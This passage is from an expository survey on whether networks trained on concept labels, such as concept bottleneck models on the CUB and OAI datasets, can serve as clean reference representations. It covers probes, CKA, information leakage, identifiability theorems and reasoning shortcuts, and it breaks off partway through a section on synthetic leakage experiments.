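# Networks trained on component attributes as imperfect reference representations

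## Component-trained networks and why they serve as a reference

A component-trained network is a neural network that has learned to predict a label's components, the simpler properties on which the label is based. For a bird species, these might be wing colour and beak shape; for an arthritis grade, bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Most classifiers train on the label alone, so their developers cannot directly tell whether such a label-only network uses the components to predict the label or does it some other way. One way to find out is to train a second network on the components and check how similar the two networks' internal representations are.

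The smallest useful case has two independent yes/no components, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each true for half of all inputs, and a label $y$ that is true if either component is true. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for a small synthetic test. One network is trained on $y$, the other on $c_1$ and $c_2$. The experimenter then runs both networks on the same inputs and compares their activations, the numbers that the units inside each network output. If the activations are similar, the experimenter infers that the network trained only on $y$ also represents the two components separately and combines them afterwards.

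A network can get $y$ right on every input without recording which of $c_1$ and $c_2$ was true. It can add up the evidence for both and check whether the total passes a threshold. This possibility is the reason for comparing it with a component-trained network.

The inference uses the component-trained network as a reference network, with its internal representation as the standard for what separate encoding looks like. That representation should therefore encode the components cleanly. If the unit for $c_1$ also holds information about $c_2$, resemblance to that unit is much weaker evidence of separate encoding.

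### Concept bottleneck models

Most of the evidence on component-trained networks comes from a design meant for another purpose. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted a radiologist to be able to check whether a network would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur, and to correct the network if it was wrong about the bone spur. Papers in this literature call components "concepts". The idea was older, with versions for recognising faces and animals from 2009, but ordinary networks had since become more accurate than those versions.

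A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes $f(g(x))$. The map $g$ takes the input $x$ to $k$ numbers, one for each component, and $f$ predicts the label from those numbers, so $f$ receives information about the input only through the $k$ concept units. Koh and colleagues built such models from ordinary networks by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss, a penalty for wrong answers, that ties each unit to one component.

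They trained the two maps in three ways. Write $L_Y$ for the penalty on the label, $L_{C_j}$ for the penalty on component $j$, and $i$ for the training example. Independent training fits each map to the true values:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\big)$$

Sequential training keeps the same $\hat g$, freezes it, and fits the label predictor to its outputs, mistakes included:

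$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)$$

Joint training fits both maps at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the components count relative to the label. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes a label-only network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the model approaches the sequential one. The choice of training scheme matters for a reference network because joint training also adjusts every concept unit to improve the label prediction, while independent and sequential training fit $g$ without the label.

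Two datasets recur throughout this literature. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Koh and colleagues used 112 of its yes/no attributes as components. The OAI data, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, are 36,369 knee X-rays, each with a severity grade and, in the version they used, ten clinical findings such as bone spurs. They reported these errors on held-out data:

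| Network | CUB, species wrong | CUB, attributes wrong | OAI, error in grade | OAI, error in findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Label-only | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

The OAI figures are root mean square errors, for a grade that runs from 0 to 3 and for findings measured in standard deviations. The bottleneck doesn't increase error on the X-rays, but it lowers accuracy on the birds by about six points. Joint training recovers most of that loss, though its attribute predictions hardly improve. Letting $f$ adapt to the predicted attributes can't explain the recovery, since sequential training does that too and gains nothing. The jointly trained units probably hold something besides the attributes.

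In CUB, all birds of a species share the same labels for all 112 components, which affects almost every result on the dataset. Single crowdworkers annotated the attributes, and their annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. A network that recognises the species can therefore score perfectly on wing colour even when the wing is not visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. OAI is closer to the two-component example in this respect, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

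$g$ can also pass its predictions to $f$ in different forms. Soft concepts are continuous values, either probabilities between 0 and 1 or the unbounded scores they are computed from, called logits, while hard concepts are predictions rounded to 0 or 1. (Parisini and colleagues use the words more narrowly. Their "soft" models are jointly trained ones that pass on probabilities, and logit models are a separate class.) Koh and colleagues passed on logits in their sequential and joint bird models. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead got 22.4% of species wrong rather than 19.9%, and they suspected that squashing the values into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder. Later designs give each component several numbers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the general form, in which $g$ outputs a vector for each component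 and a separate scoring function turns that vector into a probability. The term "concept unit" covers both the single number and the vector.

### Measuring what a representation holds

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $Z$ that takes the value $z$ with probability $p(z)$,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each component in the example. The label is true three times in four, which makes it easier to guess, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

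$$I(Z;W)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid W)$$

Here $H(Z\mid W)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once $W$ is known. If $c_1$ is true, the label is certain. If $c_1$ is false, the label equals $c_2$, which is true or false with equal probability. The remaining uncertainty averages half a bit, so $I(c_1;y)$ is 0.31 bits, and a clean unit for $c_1$ should have the same mutual information with the label. $I(c_1;c_2)$ is zero because the components are independent. Real networks have continuous activations, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

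AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is easier to compute. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

A label-only network has no concept units to score, so experimenters fit a linear probe: a small classifier that takes the finished network's activations as its input and leaves the network itself alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers. For activations $h_k$ at layer $k$ the probe computes

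$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. What comes out is a measure of how easily a linear classifier can use the activations, which is a different thing from how much information they contain. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can hold more information about the label than the layer before it. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Deeper layers lose information and arrange what is left more conveniently.

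So information may be present even when a probe fails to find it. A successful probe also does not show that training put the information there. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probes had 8% error on the raw images but 2% on the layers of an untrained network with random weights.

The two-component example gives another reason for care. Suppose the last layer of a label-only network holds nothing but $y$. A probe for $c_1$ on that layer is right 75% of the time, because $c_1$ is always false when the label is false and is true in two cases out of three when the label is true. A probe on a layer that holds only the sum $c_1+c_2$ can also reach 75%, and neither layer represents the components separately. The AUC differs, at 0.75 for the label and 0.875 for the sum, but both figures would look good in a results table.

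Koh and colleagues came closest to making this comparison in their 2020 paper. They fitted linear probes to the label-only networks and compared them with the concept units of the CBMs. On CUB, the probes got 9% of attributes wrong and the concept units 3%. Error rates are low partly because most attributes are absent from most species, so the F1 score, which rewards finding the attributes that are present, is more informative. It was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the concept units. On OAI, the probes' error was 0.68 and the concept units' was 0.53. They concluded that anyone who knows the relevant components in advance should train on them rather than hope to recover them later. The bird result is weaker evidence than it looks about what label-only networks lack. The species determines every attribute in that dataset, and the label-only network named the right species more than four times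 in five, so most of the information must have been in the network, in a form that the linear probe could not fully use. A related experiment, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), tied a label to two features built into artificial data and then trained decoders to recover each feature from the network.

Probes test one component at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for matching layers across networks. Put the activations of one layer in a matrix $A$, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, do the same for the other network in $B$, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

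$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect the formula checks whether pairs of examples that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and neither a rotation of the activations nor a change in their overall scale affects it. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately stopped there. An index that ignored every invertible linear change would, they proved, be unable to tell apart full-rank representations with at least as many units as there are examples.

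The example shows what CKA picks up. Take a perfect reference with one unit for $c_1$ and one for $c_2$, and compare it with four other representations:

| Representation | CKA with the reference |
|---|---|
| The label only | 0.47 |
| The sum $c_1+c_2$ only | 0.71 |
| Both components, one at ten times the scale of the other | 0.71 |
| Both components, rotated by 45 degrees | 1.00 |

The two middle rows show why a single CKA score is a poor basis for a conclusion, since one of those representations has lost the distinction between the components and the other has kept it perfectly. The last row shows a different problem. After the rotation, each unit mixes both components, a condition called entanglement, yet the score stays at its maximum. Uneven scales also occur in trained networks. In the experiments of *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,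 and more* (2024), small networks learned an easy feature and a hard one, which was whether a sum was odd or even. They learned the easy feature first, and it accounted for more of the variance in the activations. The hard feature appeared mainly outside the two directions of greatest variance. A similarity score that depends heavily on the directions of greatest variance will therefore mostly reflect the easy feature.

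### Four claims inside "clean encoding"

Calling a component-trained network clean implies at least four separate claims, and some of them can be true of a network when others are not.

Each unit is trained directly to predict its component, and the error rates above suggest that this training mostly succeeds. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, state the aim as maximising the mutual information $I(Z_j;C_j)$, where $Z_j$ is the unit's output and $C_j$ is the component's true value.

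Ideally, the unit also carries no information about the input beyond the true value of its component, which Almudévar and colleagues write as $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0$. Ordinary CBM training has no term that enforces this, and they point out that a unit could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. Suppose the unit for $c_1$ outputs 0.9 when both components are true, 0.8 when only $c_1$ is, 0.2 when only $c_2$ is, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the output gives $c_1$ correctly every time, and the unit's AUC is 1. But the four values also identify $c_2$ exactly, which adds a full bit of information that should not be there, and they raise the unit's information about the label from 0.31 bits to 0.81. This excess information is called concepts-task leakage when it concerns the label and interconcept leakage when it concerns other components. Researchers have been finding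 leakage in trained CBMs since *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) and Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues' *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (2021). For the unit in this example, rounding the output before passing it on would remove all of the leakage.

Rounding a unit's output gives no evidence that the unit reads the right part of the input, a property known as locality. A wing-colour unit could output a perfect 0 or 1 on every photograph by reading the bird's head. That strategy fails in the two-component example, because $c_2$ carries no information about $c_1$, but it works very well on CUB, where attributes correlate by species. Saralajew and colleagues argue this from their 82% figure, which is about how often a predictor that faithfully followed what each photograph shows would match the voted labels. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues match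 them about 97% of the time, so some of their answers must come from cues to the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) advises practitioners against treating concept predictions as "the arbiter of truth".

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for keeping these claims apart. It scores spatial grounding, leakage and purity (whether each component maps mainly to one unit) separately from accuracy, and it shows that models with high accuracy on both components and label can still be weakly grounded and leaky. None of its criteria covers the remaining claim, that another training run would give the same representation. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The component labels specify what the concept units should output, but they constrain the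 earlier layers much less. Kornblith and colleagues show that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $M$ and the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. Training does not choose among these equivalent solutions completely at random, and CKA can match corresponding layers of networks that started from different weights, so separate runs do have a good deal in common. The similarity between runs is the baseline for judging a label-only network. If two component-trained networks with different seeds reach a CKA of only 0.8 with each other, a label-only network that scores 0.8 against one of them is already as close to the reference as a second reference would be.

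## What component labels force a network to learn, in theory

Component labels affect a network only through the loss, so what they force it to learn depends on which outputs minimise that loss. For a yes/no component the usual choice is cross-entropy. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, write the penalty on one example as $-\log p(c_j\mid x)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the unit's logit $z$ into a probability. Let $\eta$ be the actual probability that the component is true given the input, and $q$ the unit's output. The expected penalty and its slope are

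$$\ell(q)=-\eta\log q-(1-\eta)\log(1-q),\qquad \ell'(q)=\frac{q-\eta}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative below $\eta$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $q=\eta$. For a continuous component with squared error as the penalty, the same reasoning puts the minimum at the component's average value for that input.

If the input determines the component, $\eta$ is 0 or 1 and the ideal output is the component's true value. A unit with that output has no leakage, because it can't contain any information about the label or the other components beyond what the true value contains. Independent and sequential training both have this ideal output.

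No trained network reaches it, because the sigmoid equals 0 or 1 only at an infinite logit. Take the leaky unit for $c_1$ described earlier, with outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that further training multiplies its logits by five:

| True components | Output before | Logit before | Output after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.99998 | 11.0 |
| $c_1$ only | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
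| $c_2$ only | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.00002 | −11.0 |

The average loss falls from 0.164 to 0.0005 (using natural logarithms), yet the four values still identify $c_2$ exactly. The probabilities have moved closer together, but the logits have moved apart, with the gap between the first two rows growing from 0.8 to 4.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is $q-c$, now at most 0.001 in size, so more training hardly changes the unit. As Debole and colleagues note, the bottleneck typically passes on logits, which are worse than probabilities here. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds strong leakage in the label-free CBM, which fits its units to similarity scores from a vision-language model, and attributes the leakage to a label predictor that reads class information from continuous activations.

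Uncertainty produces leakage even at the exact minimum. If a wing is half hidden and $\eta$ is 0.6, the ideal output is 0.6, which reveals that the wing was hard to see and may help to predict the label. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset in which the component is impossible to determine for one class and easy for the other. A classifier that received the rounded component prediction got 51.9% of labels right, about chance, and one that received the soft prediction got 99.7%. They also averaged many rounded predictions, each made with a different random set of neurons switched off, which estimates uncertainty without passing on the raw output. This gave 95.2%, so most of the gain is available from uncertainty alone.

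In real datasets, images determine their component labels to varying degrees. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' errors of about 0.53 standard deviations leave some 28% of the variance in the findings unexplained. Imperfect training may account for part of that, but probably not all of it. On CUB, the species determines every voted label, so any photograph that identifies the species determines all 112 labels.

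When the components don't fully determine the label, joint training also pushes the component outputs away from the values that minimize the concept loss. The concept loss is almost flat near its minimum, so moving an output from $\eta$ to $\eta+\delta$ increases it by only about $\delta^2/(2\eta(1-\eta))$. At $\eta=0.5$, a shift of 0.01 adds 0.0002. A label predictor with large weights can use a shift of that size, so the network can improve label accuracy with a negligible loss of component accuracy. A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty, but a smaller shift combined with larger weights reduces it again.

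### Sufficient and minimal representations

Almudévar and colleagues describe this gap with two terms from statistics. A representation is sufficient for a component if it contains everything the input reveals about that component. A sufficient representation is also minimal if it contains nothing else about the input. They argue that ordinary CBM training enforces only sufficiency.

This is compatible with the result above, in which the ideal output was both unique and clean, because that output is a probability, and the network may compute it from something richer. If the unit is a vector of sixteen numbers, the scoring function can use one of them and ignore the other fifteen, which could hold a copy of the input without raising the loss. If the unit is a logit, its sign can give the component while its size holds other information, and the added loss shrinks towards zero as the logits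 grow. The loss pushes all the way to a minimal representation only when the unit is the probability itself and the input determines the component.

A minimal unit also has no concepts-task leakage as Espinosa Zarlenga defines it. All the information in the unit comes through the true component, so by the data processing inequality the unit can't be more informative about the task label than the component is.

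Almudévar and colleagues measured how much irrelevant information remains in practice. They used two image datasets, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which record every factor behind each image, and withheld some factors from the component labels. They then trained one classifier to predict a withheld factor from the true components and another to predict it from the components plus the bottleneck. All the concept models predicted their components with 100% accuracy, but an ordinary CBM's bottleneck still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation on Shapes3D and 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position on MPI3D, neither of which was relevant to the label. The figures for label-only networks were 42.7% and 11.3%, so training on components roughly halved the irrelevant information on Shapes3D and cut it by about a third on MPI3D. Adding an explicit penalty on extra information brought both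 figures to zero, which suggests that the irrelevant information remained because nothing in ordinary CBM training pushed the network to remove it.

### Why a projection keeps so much of the input

A concept unit that reads the last hidden layer $h$ computes the logit $w\cdot h+b$, which is the position of $h$ along the direction $w$. Inputs at different positions get different logits even when they have the same component value. Lockhart and colleagues show this with four clouds of points in a plane, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The component is false for the two lower clouds and true for the two upper ones. The label, from bottom to top, is false, true, false, true, so the component doesn't help predict it. But to separate the upper clouds from the lower ones, the unit's logit has to depend on height, and height separates all four. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 85.6% of labels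 right from the unit's soft outputs and 49.5% from the rounded ones.

Each further unit adds a direction. If these directions are the rows of a matrix $C$, the logits are $s=Ch$, leaving out the constants. When $h$ has $d$ dimensions, $d$ linearly independent directions are enough to recover it exactly as $C^{+}s$, where $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$, and $d$ random directions are almost surely independent. Any linear classifier $V$ on the hidden layer then has an exact equivalent, $VC^{+}$, on the concept units' logits, whatever the units are named.

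Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state a version of this for classification: if the classes are linearly separable in a $d$-dimensional embedding, on the order of $d$ random concept vectors keep them separable with high probability. They tested this on CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, here of 512 dimensions, using strings of one to five random dictionary words as "concepts". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, eight such phrases gave 63.5% accuracy, 64 gave 89.8% and 512 gave 92.6%, against about 94.6% for a linear classifier on the full embedding. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, a thousand random phrases gave 72.8%, against 73.0% for the linear classifier. Easy classes need far fewer directions than the embedding has dimensions, but finer distinctions need more. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, 400 random phrases gave only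 52.2%, against 71.7% for the linear classifier.

These phrases are fixed text vectors, whereas a component-trained unit gets its direction from labels. If the earlier layers train too, they can remove most of the information in $h$ except the components. The argument therefore applies most directly to logits on top of a frozen pretrained network, where $h$ keeps its structure regardless of the labels. With a hundred or so components, the concept logits of a reference built that way should preserve much of the original embedding.

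### Hidden layers and the choice of reference layer

The loss at least has a unique ideal for the output of a concept unit. It has none for the layers before it, because, as Kornblith and colleagues showed, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible change $M$ to a hidden layer. For concept logits $Wh+b$,

$$(WM^{-1})(Mh)+b=Wh+b$$

Take a hidden layer with one unit for $c_1$ and one for $c_2$, and let

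$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\tfrac12 M$$

The new units hold $c_1+c_2$ and $c_1-c_2$. A label-only network could use the sum to get $y$ right without separating the components, but this network contains the same sum and still predicts the components perfectly. (Many layers can't output negative numbers, so the second unit can hold $c_1-c_2+1$ instead, and the next layer can subtract the 1.) The next layer can also undo multiplying one unit by ten, which lowered CKA to 0.71 in the earlier comparison.

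Some theorems limit this freedom. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) considers models whose label probabilities are proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for each label. Its main theorem is that if two such models give the same probabilities everywhere, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem assumes a diversity condition, that the differences between label vectors span the whole space, so an $M$-dimensional representation requires at least $M+1$ suitable labels. *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample where this condition fails, using a two-dimensional representation and the label vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All three have the same first coordinate, so adding anything to the first coordinate of $f(x)$ changes every label's score equally and leaves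 the probabilities the same. The counterexample adds a rapidly oscillating cosine, and no linear map relates the resulting representation to the original.

For yes/no components, the corresponding condition is that $W$ has as many independent rows as $h$ has dimensions. Real component sets usually have far fewer components than this requires. ResNet-18, a common choice, has 512 units in its last hidden layer, so at least 400 directions have no effect on the concept units when the components are the 112 bird attributes, and at least 502 when they are the ten arthritis findings. The theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close while their representations remain dissimilar. The construction lets the label vectors grow without limit, much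 as logits do late in training.

Trained networks do differ in this way. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) sorted the filters of a middle layer into 16 groups by how similarly they respond. Their organisation score is the geometric mean of two scores, one for whether each group serves a single component and one for whether each component's filters sit in a single group. On CUB, an ordinary CBM and one with an added term that rewards such grouping had almost the same component accuracy (90.8% and 90.6%) but organisation scores of 0.50 and 0.62. A third model, which gives each component a vector, had the highest component accuracy (91.5%) and the lowest organisation score (0.36). Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the spread may be chance.

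The choice of reference layer therefore involves a trade-off. The labels specify what the concept units should output, but a perfect reference there would only reproduce the component labels, which the experimenter already has. For one of their scores, Almudévar and colleagues use no reference network and compute CKA between a representation and the labels. Only the hidden layers can add something that the labels lack, such as how a network might compute wing colour from pixels. But the labels don't specify what the hidden layers should represent, so a hidden layer of a component-trained network is one possible solution among many, and a label-only network that fails to match it may still encode every component.

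### When labels guarantee that a unit depends on one factor

Researchers on disentanglement, who aim for representations with one factor in each unit, have studied what labels guarantee. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split the goal into two properties. Suppose factors such as size, shape and colour generate an image, and an encoder maps the image to one code per factor. The code for size is *consistent* if it stays the same whenever size does, even when the other factors vary. It is *restricted* to size if changing the size alone changes no other code. One would want a concept unit to be consistent.

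Their first theorem is that labels for a factor guarantee consistency. It concerns a model that learns to both generate and encode images, but the conclusion also holds for a plain classifier, because a unit that outputs the true value on every input cannot change while that value stays fixed. Their second theorem is that the same labels do not guarantee restriction. In the counterexample, the labelled factor is an angle, and the two unlabelled factors are the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a disc. The learned model rotates the point by the angle. Rotation does not change the distribution of points, so the model matches the data and the labels exactly, yet its codes for the point now depend on the angle. Similarly, a component-trained network could have a perfect unit for wing colour and still encode wing colour in unlabelled parts of its representation. Labelling every factor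 rules this out.

In practice, consistency and restriction correlated strongly across 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained on Shapes3D. Each model's supervision was aimed at one property of one or a few factors. The supervision doesn't guarantee this correlation, so they attribute it to the models' built-in tendencies, but they leave open why those tendencies produce it.

The theorems assume that the input reveals every factor exactly, that the encoder and generator are continuous, and that the learned model matches the data distribution perfectly. The rules for combining guarantees about overlapping sets of factors also require a connected range of data, in which any combination can be reached from any other by changing one set at a time. The first assumption fails when a bird's wings are hidden or an X-ray is ambiguous, and finite training doesn't produce a perfect match. CUB also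 fits the connectedness requirement poorly. With one attribute vector per species, it contains at most 200 of the $2^{112}$ possible combinations, so changing a single attribute usually gives a combination that isn't in the dataset.

Consistency is also a weaker requirement than it sounds on such data, because it covers only the combinations of attributes that occur in the dataset. If wing colour and head colour always go together, the wing-colour unit that responds to the bird's head is perfectly consistent, although it fails the locality requirement.

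*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) offers tools for proving when a model can recover concepts without labels. Extending them to weak supervision may give more general results, but the paper leaves this for future work.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Labels for the final task constrain the components far less. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gets the label right from the wrong components. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for counting them. To apply it to the two-component example, we fix the rule that $y$ is true if either unit is on, then count the assignments of true components to units that keep every label right. The pair (0, 0) must map to itself. Each of the other three pairs can map to any of those three, which gives 27 assignments, of which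 one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut maps all three to (1, 1), so both units encode only the label.

If the network learns the rule too, 216 combinations of assignment and rule fit the data perfectly. Eight of these are equivalent to the truth, up to swapping or negating the units. Bortolotti and colleagues call the other 208 joint reasoning shortcuts. In their own example, the components are two handwritten digits and the label is whether their sum is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they report 64 shortcuts for a fixed rule and about 100,000 for a learned one.

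Shortcuts provably cannot occur under certain conditions. The input must determine the components, the components must determine the label, and the label predictor must never become more confident by spreading probability over component values that lead to different labels. If the count of joint shortcuts is then zero, every model that fits the label data perfectly has the right components and the right rule, apart from swaps and relabellings. The condition on the label predictor fails for CBMs in general but holds for several popular designs. The zero count is harder to achieve. When the label was the sum of two digits, which allows no shortcuts, a CBM trained without any component labels recovered the digits with an F1 score of 0.99. When the label was only whether the sum was odd, the score fell to 0.09, although label F1 was still 0.90. In both tasks the network processed each digit separately,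 which made recovery easier than it would be for an ordinary image. Whether a network trained only on labels has to learn the components may therefore depend on which label it predicts.

If the input determines the components, full component labels determine which components a network learns, but not the rule it uses to combine them. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on pairs of digits that were both even, both odd, or odd then even, and tested it on pairs that were even then odd. Subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's gives the right label on all the training pairs and the wrong one on the test pairs. With full component labels, the model's label F1 was 0.97 on familiar combinations and 0.40 on the new ones. Further training of the label predictor on true components and their labels raised F1 on the new combinations to 0.97. In the two-component example, all four combinations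 occur, so the data determine the rule. CUB has at most 200 combinations, so many rules fit it equally well. A CBM trained on CUB is therefore a poor standard for how a label-only network should combine the attributes, even if it predicts the attributes perfectly.

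## Experiments that find extra information in concept units

The usual loss functions allow a concept unit to hold more information than its component, but trained networks might not store any extra. Researchers began to test this in 2021 by comparing two label predictors, one given the outputs of the concept units and the other given the true component values. If the units hold only their components, no predictor that uses their outputs can beat the best predictor that uses the true values. If one does, the units must hold other information about the label.

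### One component at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues made this comparison on the knee X-rays. They trained CBMs with a single concept unit, one model for each of the ten clinical findings, to predict the arthritis grade. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of the same finding. The table gives the root mean square error in the grade, with each figure averaged over five training runs:

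| Model | One finding, range | One finding, mean | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model beat the oracle on every finding. Its errors were close to the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues reported for a label-only network with no bottleneck. A single unit, supposedly for one finding such as bone spurs, therefore held nearly everything that an ordinary network can learn about the grade from the X-ray. Margeloiu and colleagues attribute this to two factors. The unit outputs a continuous number while the finding takes only a few values, which leaves room for other information, and joint training rewards the network for using that room. They kept Koh and colleagues' weight on the component loss ($\lambda=1$) and acknowledge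 that the results depend heavily on this choice.

They describe the sequential and independent models as performing about as well as the oracle, and suggest that independent training may be the only safe option. But the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten findings and the same error on the tenth. The largest gap was 0.09, while the standard deviation between runs was below 0.01. So the units probably held some extra information even though the label played no part in training them. The independent model did better than the oracle on six findings and worse on two. Its label predictor was trained only on true values, so it could not learn to use any other information in the units' output.

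With all ten findings, the oracle's error was 0.16, far below any network's, so the comparison can't detect leakage. The joint model's units may still leak just as much. The test works only when the true components are poor predictors of the label. Debole and colleagues build a leakage score on the same idea, starting with the components that correlate least with the label.

### Digits missing from the data

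Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their two components were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every image. They trained a component predictor on these labels, froze it, and trained a second network to tell from its two output probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was 69% accurate, even though a component that never varies carries no information and should have left it at 50%.

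The ideal output here is zero for every image, but a trained network gets closer to zero for some images than for others. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the difference to each image's distance from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else, much as in Lockhart and colleagues' example with four clouds of points. To check this, they compared the units' activations with the images' first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". Position along the first principal component alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

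Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with a nearest-neighbour classifier as the label predictor. It got 67.3% of labels right from the soft outputs and 50.5% from the rounded ones. They also ran a version with no digits removed. In that version, the two components determine the label for about a fifth of the images and the rest can only be guessed with 50% accuracy, so a predictor using the true component values would get about 60% right. The classifier got 59.6% from the rounded outputs and 64.2% from the soft ones. Leakage still occurred when the components were present in the data, but the soft outputs' advantage fell from about 17 points to 4 or 5.

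The amount of extra information also depends on design choices unrelated to the components' meaning. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used points in a plane with three mutually exclusive components. The true components predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the raw coordinates predicted it with 99.3%. A component predictor with unbounded outputs identified the right component 87.0% of the time, yet a second network predicted the label from those outputs with 95.9% accuracy. This was possible because the outputs kept most of the data's original geometry. When the researchers squashed the outputs into the range from 0 to 1, label accuracy fell to 89.5%, still 15 points higher than with the true components.

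The components don't need to mean anything either. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of pixel values with random planes and used the side on which each image fell as a component label. They trained networks on these labels and used the soft outputs to tell odd digits from even ones, with images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 only. One random component gave 59% accuracy, ten gave 83% and a hundred gave 92%, against 99% from the pixels themselves. (Rounded versions of random components carry information too, though less, which limits rounding as a remedy.)

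These experiments are more relevant to a reference network than the joint models are, because an experimenter who wants a clean reference can leave the label out of training. In all of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments so far, the component predictor was trained without the label.

### A missing component and a spare unit

To test joint training, Mahinpei and colleagues built a small dataset whose exact limits are easy to calculate. They drew three independent numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The components $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ record whether each number is positive, and the label is true if at least two of them are. The network's inputs are seven nonlinear functions of the numbers, such as $\sin(w)+w$.

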